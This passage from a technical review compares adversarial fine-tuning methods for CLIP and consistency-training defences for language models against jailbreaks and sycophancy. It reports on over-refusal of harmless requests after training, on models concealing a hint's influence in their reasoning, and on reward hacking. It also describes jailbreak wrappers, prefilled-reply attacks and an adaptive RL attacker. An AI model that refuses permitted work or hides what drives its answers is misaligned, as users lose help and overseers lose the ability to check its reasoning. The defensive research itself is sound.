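$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),w)-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),w)\big| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\rho}$$

The limit keeps the drift to at most √ρ times the embedding's length, so by the bound that Schlarmann and colleagues proved for FARE, any cosine can change by at most 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the value in most of the ViT-B/32 runs, that is 0.63. This is a large change for CLIP, because the cosine between a photograph and the right class name is usually only around 0.2 to 0.35, and the closest wrong names often come within a few hundredths of it. A cosine of 0.30 could fall to −0.33 without breaking the guarantee.

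Like the bound for FARE, this one is about twice the true maximum, but even that maximum, 0.32, is larger than the cosine of 0.30 for "dog" in the earlier example. To protect that example, where "cat" has a cosine of 0.25, the 2√ρ guarantee would need ρ below 0.00016, more than 600 times smaller than the value used. The guarantee also covers only images that meet the limit, and LORE enforces that limit approximately and only on its training images. The evidence that LORE preserves accuracy is therefore experimental.

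The limit did control the drift. As Khodabandeh and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01, the average cosine between the student's and the teacher's clean embeddings fell from about 0.99 to about 0.955. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed between about 70% and 72%, while robust accuracy, measured against an attack not named in the plot, rose from under 10% to about 25%. Over that range, tightening the limit gave up much more robust accuracy than it saved in clean accuracy.

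### Zero-shot results

The main comparison uses CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, which Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet without labels. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 13 other datasets. The attacks are the first two in AutoAttack, run for 100 steps each at the perturbation limits shown.

| Encoder and training limit | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
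| FARE, 1/255 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| LORE, 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| LORE, 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

At the same training limit, LORE has higher accuracy than FARE in every column. It recovers about an eighth of the clean accuracy that FARE loses when trained at 1/255, and a little under 30% when trained at 2/255 or 4/255. The gain is uneven across datasets, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for about 40% of the average improvement at the two larger limits. At 2/255, clean accuracy rises from 51.1% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100, but only from 49.7% to 51.0% on Stanford Cars.

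Lowering FARE's training limit from 4/255 to 2/255 raises clean accuracy by 9.4 points, more than the 5.5 points gained by switching from FARE to LORE at 4/255. The lower limit also makes FARE slightly more robust to attacks at 1/255, but it halves accuracy under attack at 4/255. For either method, training at 4/255 is worthwhile only if attackers can change pixels by 2/255 or more.

LORE still achieves combinations of clean accuracy and robustness that FARE doesn't. LORE trained at 1/255 is nearly as robust to 1/255 attacks as FARE trained at 2/255 (38.7% and 39.4%), and its clean accuracy is 6.4 points higher.

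The difference widens with stronger training attacks. At 10/255, FARE keeps 28.0% clean accuracy, while LORE, with ρ raised to 0.2, keeps 41.2%. But neither encoder is more robust to attacks at 4/255 than one trained with the same method at 4/255, so there is little reason to train CLIP at such a large limit.

### DINOv2 and other encoders

Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, and tested it on ImageNet with a fixed classifier on top. The classifier is fitted to the original encoder's embeddings, so drift should directly reduce its accuracy. The attack is APGD.

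| Encoder and training limit | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, 1/255 | LORE, 1/255 | FARE, 4/255 | LORE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14, 4/255 | 69.2% | 77.3% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| ViT-S/14, 8/255 | 55.1% | 75.1% | 48.9% | 55.9% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| ViT-B/14, 4/255 | 78.3% | 80.2% | 71.9% | 73.5% | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B/14, 8/255 | 69.4% | 80.5% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 44.1% | 48.5% |

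LORE's gains in clean accuracy range from 1.9 to 20 points and are larger after training at 8/255 than at 4/255, but in three of the four cases much of the gain disappears under a very weak attack. For the ViT-B/14 trained at 8/255, LORE's lead shrinks from 11.1 points on clean images to 1.2 points at 1/255. For the ViT-S/14 trained at 4/255, a lead of 8.1 points vanishes. In these cases, LORE mostly recovers correct answers that an attacker can easily overturn, as one would expect from a student that stays closer to an undefended teacher. These gains are still useful when most images are unaltered.

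On ImageNet-100, LORE also beat FARE with three other CLIP encoders. However, the paper's robust accuracies for the ConvNeXt-B encoders trained at 8/255 can't all be right. They are higher against 8/255 attacks (43.4% for FARE and 47.2% for LORE) than against 4/255 attacks (35.7% and 38.3%). An attacker with the larger limit can make every change that the smaller limit allows, so accuracy should not rise with the limit.

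### Five updates for every one

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained FARE and LORE for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, but LORE updates the encoder five times per batch and FARE updates it once. If the ViT-B/32 runs at 1/255 and 2/255 used all eight available GPUs with 448 images on each, two epochs of ImageNet come to about 715 batches, so FARE would make about 715 updates and LORE nearly 3,600.

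When Khodabandeh and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from one to three or five, LORE's clean and robust accuracy both improved. They don't report a run where FARE also gets five updates per batch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the drift limit from that of the extra updates.

FARE's training may have stopped before it found the best network. A limit on drift can only remove networks from the search, so if training always found the best network, FARE's worst-case loss could never be higher than LORE's. Yet LORE is more robust. Khodabandeh and colleagues conclude that the limit steers training away from poor solutions, but five times as many updates could produce a similar improvement.

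Results from Schlarmann and colleagues strengthen the doubt. Their own FARE version of ViT-B/32, trained at 1/255, matched LORE's clean accuracy on the 13 datasets and was at most 0.7 points behind LORE under attack at each of the three limits. LORE therefore has little lead over this baseline, though the two attack tests may have used different images. The weaker FARE baseline may have needed more updates. This comparison covers only the smallest training limit, where LORE's gain in clean accuracy was small anyway.

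The results are mixed when the methods are compared by training time, which is a fairer measure than epochs. A ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100 reached 35% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 in 31 minutes with LORE and 98 minutes with FARE. A ConvNeXt-B took 63 minutes with LORE and 40 with FARE. These times don't show how much clean accuracy each method had kept when it reached the target.

### A clean term for selected images

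SAAD-C, from *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025), also varies the weight of a clean term from image to image. But it distills adversarially trained teachers from RobustBench into smaller students such as ResNet-18, so it doesn't test a frozen clean teacher.

Lee and Chung wanted to know why some of the most robust teachers produce students with poor robustness. They found that these teachers remain very confident on images attacked to fool the student, which leads the student to overfit. Their basic method, SAAD, weights each image's distillation loss by the entropy H of the teacher's class probabilities for the attacked image. Entropy is zero when the teacher is certain and reaches log C when it gives all C classes equal probability. SAAD-C adds a clean term that is strongest where SAAD's own weight is weakest:

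$$\beta\left(1-\frac{H\big(t(x+\delta)\big)}{\log C}\right) D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s_\theta(x)\big)$$

With ten classes, a teacher that assigns 99% probability to one class and splits the rest evenly among the others has an entropy of 0.08, so the clean term gets 97% of its full weight β. If the teacher instead splits its probability 60 to 40 between two classes, the entropy is 0.67 and the clean term gets 71% of β.

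The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The CIFAR-10 teacher is the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench.

| Student and data | SAAD, clean | SAAD-C, clean | SAAD, AutoAttack | SAAD-C, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.27% | 85.54% | 50.34% | 50.14% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 82.04% | 85.16% | 49.88% | 49.34% |
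| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 59.57% | 27.58% | 27.21% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 57.16% | 57.33% | 23.42% | 22.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the clean term raises clean accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points and lowers robustness by about half a point or less. On the datasets with more classes, it adds almost no clean accuracy, and on Tiny ImageNet it lowers robustness by more than it raises clean accuracy. Several earlier distillation methods also included a clean term, but Lee and Chung report that the developers set its weight to zero in practice because it reduced robustness too much. The fixed-weight term in LORE's tests also had a poor trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

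SAAD-C's rule might work badly with an undefended teacher. An undefended network is often confidently wrong on an attacked image, so its predictions have low entropy. SAAD would then give little weight to the attacked images that the student has to learn robustness from. LORE's rule avoids this because it depends only on the drift of clean embeddings.

### Beyond the training images

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead attributes CLIP's loss of ability during adversarial fine-tuning to the use of a classification task, which departs from the image-and-caption training that gave CLIP its general knowledge. This criticism applies more directly to TeCoA and PMG-AFT than to LORE, which uses no class labels. But LORE also trains only on ImageNet photographs, and its drift limit applies only to them. On EuroSAT's satellite images, clean accuracy after training at 2/255 was 23.0% for LORE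 and 18.4% for FARE, compared with 46.1% for the original CLIP.

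## Does the same method work for language models?

A version of the method works for language models, but with more reservations than for images. A model can be trained to treat a request that comes with jailbreak text or the user's opinion as a frozen copy of the original model treats the same request without it. In the main tests, this stopped most jailbreaks and made models less likely to agree with users' mistakes, with little loss of general knowledge. But some models refused more harmless requests, and later tests by other teams were less favourable. Robustness is also harder to measure than for images, because there is no limit on what an attacker may write.

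### Matching the answer or the activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. Both train on pairs of prompts, a clean one containing only the question or request and a wrapped one that adds jailbreak text or a user's opinion.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the model's output. Chua and colleagues developed it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The original model answers the clean prompt, and the student learns to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt:

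$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}\big(\cdot \mid p_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here π gives the probability of an answer y to a prompt p, θ are the student's weights and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ the weights before fine-tuning.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches what the model computes while it processes the prompt. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to it. ACT pulls these vectors towards the original model's:

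$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|_2^2$$

h is the vector of token t after layer l, and the average runs over all layers and all compared tokens.

Both methods use frozen targets. In BCT, the initial model generates all the answers before training starts. In ACT, it computes the target vectors, which the optimiser treats as constants. Both methods therefore resemble FARE and ARREST, whose frozen clean teacher also receives only clean inputs.

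BCT compares only answer tokens, while ACT compares only prompt tokens. When Irpan and colleagues applied ACT's loss to every position in the prompt, training diverged, so they limited it to the longest sequence of tokens that ends both prompts. If a user writes "I like answer A" before a question, this shared ending contains the whole question, but if a jailbreak adds a reminder to stay in character after the request, it contains little more than the markers that close the user's message.

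Both methods take their wrapped prompts from a list that stays fixed while the student changes, whereas PGD-based training searches for the worst input at each step.

### Resisting a user's opinion

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with and without such a preference added to the questions. Accuracy on the unmodified questions corresponds to clean accuracy.

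| Model | Resists opinion, original | Resists, ACT | Resists, BCT | MMLU, original | MMLU, ACT | MMLU, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

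Both methods made the Gemma models 10 to 15 points more resistant, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. The trade-off is much better than for images, but the student only has to ignore one sentence of a familiar kind, whereas an image classifier has to withstand the worst change within the limit.

The choice of teacher can matter a lot. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% when the answers came from its own original weights. In the jailbreak experiments, however, answers from the more recent Gemini 2.0 Flash left the model more willing to help with harmless requests than its own answers did.

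A model can also keep a good MMLU score while becoming less likely to use a correct hint from a user. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods. They then took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added either a correct hint or a wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. Ignoring the hint minimises the training loss for all four methods, so training doesn't reward a model for distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones.

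The effect also depended on the hint's position. In training, every hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than before.

Copying a whole answer also teaches the model not to mention hints, because the teacher never receives the hint and so never mentions one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that when a hint still changed a model's answer after BCT, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning much less often than before, which makes the hint's influence harder to detect. The paper's alternative uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model picks the suggested option. It reduced sycophancy on unfamiliar kinds of hint at least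 as well as BCT did, and the models mostly continued to mention the hints.

As with images, the student also copies the teacher's faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to models deliberately trained to misbehave. In models trained to be sycophantic, each method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. But the methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

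### Resisting jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and wrapped each in several ways, such as role play or a long list of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the original model refused the bare request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model and ensured that every target was a refusal.

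The table shows how often jailbreaks from a different set, ClearHarm, succeeded, and how often the models answered harmless requests from WildJailbreak that resemble harmful ones. Another model judged the replies.

| Model | Jailbreaks succeed, original | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
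| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model but also caused more unnecessary refusals. The increase was 3 to 8 points on the Gemma models and 25 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The WildJailbreak set has only 105 harmless requests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference for Gemini is far too large for that. Irpan and colleagues note that some other BCT settings gave Gemini smaller safety gains and fewer refusals. In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall, partly because it is simpler to run.

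The most likely reason for the gap is that BCT trains the words of the refusal directly, while ACT does not train the answer. After ACT, the jailbreak text in the prompt can still influence each new token the model writes. An experiment on sycophancy supports this. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt, to simulate a perfect result for ACT. The model resisted the user's opinion 86% of the time, up from 49%, and they suggest that some of the remaining failures arose because the model could still attend to the opinion while it answered. Replies to jailbreaks are much longer than answers to multiple-choice questions, so the prompt has more tokens to influence. Jailbreaks that add text after the request also weaken ACT, because they shorten the ending of the prompt that ACT trains on.

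The two losses don't substitute for each other. In the sycophancy tests on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the student's activations further from ACT's targets, and ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Applying both to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same jailbreak results as BCT alone.

A later comparison casts doubt on BCT's lead. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added a method that matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other. Averaged over five models, this method reduced jailbreaks most, with ACT within the margin of error. On Gemma 3 27B, ClearHarm jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time before BCT and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had measured a fall from 76.4% to 11.0%. The rates before training differ so much that the two teams must have used different jailbreak prompts or judged responses differently.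 Gautam and colleagues also describe this BCT run as one of their strong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 51%.

BCT did better than the losses on activations and attention when the attacker supplied the first words of the model's own reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks on harmful requests, while the other losses provided almost no training signal, probably because the tokens the two inputs share come before the attacker's words. A language model computes each token's vector only from the tokens up to that point, so the vectors for the shared tokens already match.

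### What keeps harmless answers in place?

FARE's worst-case loss also limits drift on clean images, but BCT and ACT have no such built-in limit. Their jailbreak training data contains only harmful requests, so no term in the loss keeps the student's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. This may explain the unnecessary refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples would reduce these refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

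Other defences do include such a term. Circuit breakers fine-tune a model to disrupt its internal activations on harmful text, and latent adversarial training makes it withstand worst-case changes to its activations. Both are commonly combined with a loss on harmless prompts that preserves ordinary behaviour. In circuit breakers, this loss has the form

$$\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{harmless}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(p_{\text{harmless}})\big\|_2$$

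The loss matches the student to the original model on the same unmodified prompt, much like LORE's limit on drift. Like PMG-AFT's teacher term, this loss can't make a model robust on its own, whereas in BCT and ACT the matching itself produces the robustness.

The two kinds of term can be combined. Chua and colleagues' BCT recipe mixes wrapped prompts with general instructions, and Imran and colleagues follow it, using equal numbers of each. The targets for the instructions are the model's own answers, so this half of the data trains the model to keep its original behavior on clean prompts.

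### No perturbation limit and no standard attack

Adversarial training on images approximates the worst change within a size limit, ε. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, so no similar limit defines a worst case for language models. Added text can also legitimately change the best answer, as a correct hint does.

These studies also lack a shared equivalent of AutoAttack. Irpan and colleagues tested on fixed sets of jailbreaks, including some kinds the models hadn't trained on, but no attacker adapted the jailbreaks to the defended models. The jailbreak success rates they report therefore likely understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

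Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did run an adaptive attack. They compared BCT with their own method, OPCT, which also uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The student writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and the teacher, which receives only the clean prompt, scores every token:

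$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{wrapped}}\big) - \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, p_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. If the student has a 0.6 probability of starting its reply with "Sure", and the teacher, given only the bare request, has a 0.001 probability of doing so, then δ is 6.4 and training makes the word less likely. OPCT corrects the answers the student currently tends to write, whereas BCT trains on one fixed answer.

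Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model as the attacker. They trained it separately against each defended model and rewarded it when that model gave harmful replies. The attacker then had eight sessions of five attempts at each of 83 new harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, original | BCT | OPCT | Adaptive attack, original | BCT | OPCT |
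|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive attacker succeeded against BCT on one request in six, although BCT had looked almost perfect against the fixed jailbreaks. OPCT resisted this attacker much better. The attack is far from a worst case, because the attacker is a small model that works only from the replies and their scores, and its examples were all role play and invented scenarios. An attacker with access to the weights could use gradients, as PGD does.

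BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, compared with 88.4% after OPCT. Han and colleagues trained BCT at ten times OPCT's learning rate and for five to nine passes through the data, while Irpan and colleagues used one pass. Gentler settings might have done less damage.

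OPCT also reduced accuracy, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on the mathematics problems and from 57.1% to 37.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

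## How much of the robustness survives strong adaptive attack?

PMG-AFT loses almost half of its reported robustness under stronger attacks. FARE has held up better, including against 10,000-step attacks on LLaVA, but its zero-shot classification results come from only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Strong tests are important for such methods because an earlier matching defence, adversarial logit pairing, looked robust until other researchers attacked it properly.

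### How logit pairing failed

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues claimed that logit pairing gave an ImageNet classifier 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. A targeted attack has to make the network choose one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. A few months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model within the same limit and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Their attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

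Engstrom and colleagues used ordinary PGD with more steps. They first ran the developers' own evaluation code and found that raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own version for up to 1,000 steps. The loss surface around individual images was sometimes lower and bumpier than an undefended network's, so PGD needed more steps, but at 16/255 accuracy still fell to roughly 0% for both the defended and undefended networks.

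The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may come from different networks, because Kannan and colleagues told their critics that the published results used unreleased models.

A matching loss can make a network look more robust than it is because training uses only the attacked images that PGD finds. If the network changes so that PGD gets stuck before it reaches a harmful image, the loss falls just as it would if the harmful image no longer existed. Testing with the same short attack gives a good result in both cases.

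Two features of logit pairing made this more likely. It applied the label loss only to clean images, so attacked images entered training only through the matching term, and its training attacks targeted particular wrong classes instead of maximising the loss. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that both depart from the min-max formula. ARREST and PMG-AFT apply the label loss to attacked images. FARE and LORE, like logit pairing, get their robustness from the matching term alone, but their training attack maximises the same loss that the student minimises.

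Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions of logit pairing on more data. They tried many combinations of step size and step count, then ran the best one from many random starting points. An image counted as robust only if every run failed. The table compares one run at default settings with their strongest attack, on 1,000 images per dataset. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

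| Training | Data and limit | PGD, default settings, one run | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | MNIST, 76.5/255 | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.6% | 7.3% |
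| Adversarial training with logit pairing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Logit pairing, fine-tuned from an ImageNet network | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 31.8% | 3.6% |

Clean logit pairing matches the logits of random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither trains on attacked images, and almost all of their apparent robustness disappeared under strong attack. The versions of adversarial training in the table, which use half clean and half attacked images, kept much more of theirs. Adding logit pairing to them gained 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, although Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure these gains were real. The network in the last row is closest to adversarial fine-tuning because it started from a network trained on the full ImageNet. It lost nearly nine tenths of its reported robustness.

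### What a convincing test includes

These failures, together with the way matching losses work, suggest what a test of such a defence should include:

1. Attack the final decision and also the matched representation. A student may have learned to resist only the loss that its training attack used. For an encoder that other systems use, a shifted embedding does damage even if zero-shot classification still gives the right answer.
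2. Use targeted losses as well as cross-entropy, because cross-entropy can lose its gradient when the network is very confident.
3. Try several step sizes and run the attack until more steps no longer help. On MNIST, a larger step and 200 steps instead of 40 lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, before any restarts.
4. Restart from many random points. If one start in 1,000 leads to a wrong answer, a single run succeeds with a probability of 0.1%, 100 runs with about 10%, and 10,000 runs almost always. For some MNIST images, Mosbach and colleagues found a successful attack only from rare starting points.
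5. Add an attack that needs no gradients. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the slope from the loss at randomly shifted points. It isn't enough by itself, because a single run left logit squeezing with 54.1% on MNIST, far above the 5.0% under the best PGD.
6. Attack the public original model and try the resulting images on the student. If they fool the student more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack has failed.
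7. Check that the attack nearly always succeeds on the undefended model, and that the student's accuracy falls to zero at large limits. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier that still gets images of several classes right has survived only because the attack is too weak.

AutoAttack covers much of this list, including a gradient-free method called Square Attack. It doesn't target the matched representation or include adversarial images made for another model.

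### PMG-AFT under PGD and AutoAttack

Most PMG-AFT results use ten-step PGD at 1/255, but Wang and colleagues also ran standard AutoAttack at the same limit. The table gives average robust accuracy over their 16 datasets.

| Network | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% | 10% |
| TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% | 38% |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% | 56% |

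PMG-AFT is still the most robust of the three, and its lead over TeCoA grows from 5.0 to 7.6 points. But CIFAR-10, STL-10, Caltech-256 and SUN397 account for 60% of that lead, and TeCoA is ahead on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset used to train both, at 16.99% to 13.39%.

PMG-AFT's 14-point drop is unusually large. The WideResNet-50-2 in the earlier ImageNet comparison lost only 6 points between PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255, though that PGD attack had 100 steps, which explains some of the difference. But ten steps are usually enough against an undefended network, and here the undefended CLIP still classified 17.38% of the attacked images correctly. When Xing and colleagues also ran ten-step PGD at 1/255 on the original CLIP, it classified only 2.70% correctly, so something in the first attack was weak.

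One suspect is the scale of the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Dividing CLIP's cosines by the temperature, as in TeCoA's loss, amounts to multiplying them by a constant κ, usually 100. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \kappa\sum_{k}\big(p_k - [k=y]\big)\,\nabla_x s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the image's cosine with class k, $p_k$ is the probability of that class, and [k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The attack lowers the correct class's cosine and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose "dog" is correct with a cosine of 0.30, "cat" has 0.25, and 198 other classes have 0.15 each. With κ = 100, "cat" gets 99% of the upward push. With κ = 1, the probabilities are nearly equal, so "cat" gets 0.6% and most of the push goes to classes whose cosines are too low to overtake that of "dog".

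Wang and colleagues leave the scale κ out of their formulas, but so do Schlarmann and colleagues and Xing and colleagues, so the omission is weak evidence about their code. The results on PCAM, the tumour dataset, suggest that the scale isn't the whole explanation. With only two classes, the gradient always points in the direction that raises the wrong class and lowers the right one. The scale changes the gradient's length, which PGD ignores because it uses only the sign. Yet the original CLIP scored 51.61% on PCAM under Wang and colleagues' PGD, close to its 53.40% on clean images. It scored 0.16% under their AutoAttack and 0.08% under Xing and colleagues' PGD.

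The PGD steps may therefore have been too small. Wang and colleagues' printed formula for PGD multiplies the step size by the gradient rather than by its sign. If their code did the same, a small gradient would have produced tiny steps. They also used ten-step PGD at 1/255 to make the training images, so a weak attack may have affected training as well as testing. The AutoAttack results don't depend on how they wrote PGD, so they are the better measure of PMG-AFT's robustness.

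Even those results may be somewhat high. The original CLIP kept 8.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 0.74% under Xing and colleagues' simpler attack. The two papers may have prepared these small images differently.

### FARE, LORE and ARREST

The zero-shot tests of FARE and LORE used only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, and on PCAM Schlarmann and colleagues ran only APGD-CE, because the DLR loss needs at least three classes. An image that survives these attacks may still fall to FAB or Square Attack, so adding those two could lower the published robust accuracies but not raise them. The size of any drop is uncertain. Of the four attacks, Square Attack is the best suited to detecting a network that seems robust only because its gradients are unhelpful to an attacker.

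Other evidence makes it unlikely that FARE would fail as logit pairing did. The two attacks reduced the undefended ViT-L/14 to 0.0% accuracy at 2/255. They included targeted DLR, which is stronger than the untargeted version used in the original tests of TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked the matched representation with 100 steps at 4/255, but they measured only how far the embeddings moved, not how many answers changed.

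Accuracy also falls towards zero as the perturbation limit grows. A ViT-B/32 that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with FARE at 1/255 scored 62.1% on clean ImageNet images, 32.9% at 1/255, 12.2% at 2/255 and 0.2% at 4/255. An attack that was getting stuck would probably leave some accuracy at four times the training limit. LORE's results for ConvNeXt-B are less reassuring because accuracy was higher at 8/255 than at 4/255.

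ARREST has been tested more completely than PMG-AFT. Suzuki and colleagues ran all four attacks at 8/255 for their main CIFAR-10 results, including the comparison with and without the matching loss. The 1.46-point gain in robust accuracy from distillation was therefore measured under a strong attack, whereas PMG-AFT's ablation used the weak PGD attack.

### Attacks on FARE inside LLaVA

Attacking a complete vision-language model is harder, because its output is a sentence and not a class. Schlarmann and colleagues used an attack in several stages, on 500 images per dataset. For captions, it works as follows:

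1. Run APGD for 100 steps against each of the five reference captions in turn, to make the model less likely to write that caption. These runs use 16-bit numbers, which are fast but imprecise.
2. Score the model's caption after each run. Stop attacking an image once its score is below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal average.
3. Attack the remaining images again with 32-bit numbers, starting from the most damaging change found so far.

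For question answering, the attack uses the five most common reference answers and adds runs that push the model towards answering "Maybe" or "Word". The stopping rule slightly overstates robustness, because an image with a score of 9 keeps that score.

Schlarmann and Hein published a simpler attack in 2023 that used 32-bit numbers throughout. The table compares the two attacks on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images from each test. The FARE encoder was trained at 4/255.

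| Encoder and test | Older attack, 2/255 | Staged attack, 2/255 | Older attack, 4/255 | Staged attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, COCO captions | 5.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE, COCO captions | 67.9 | 30.4 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Original CLIP, VQAv2 | 6.9% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
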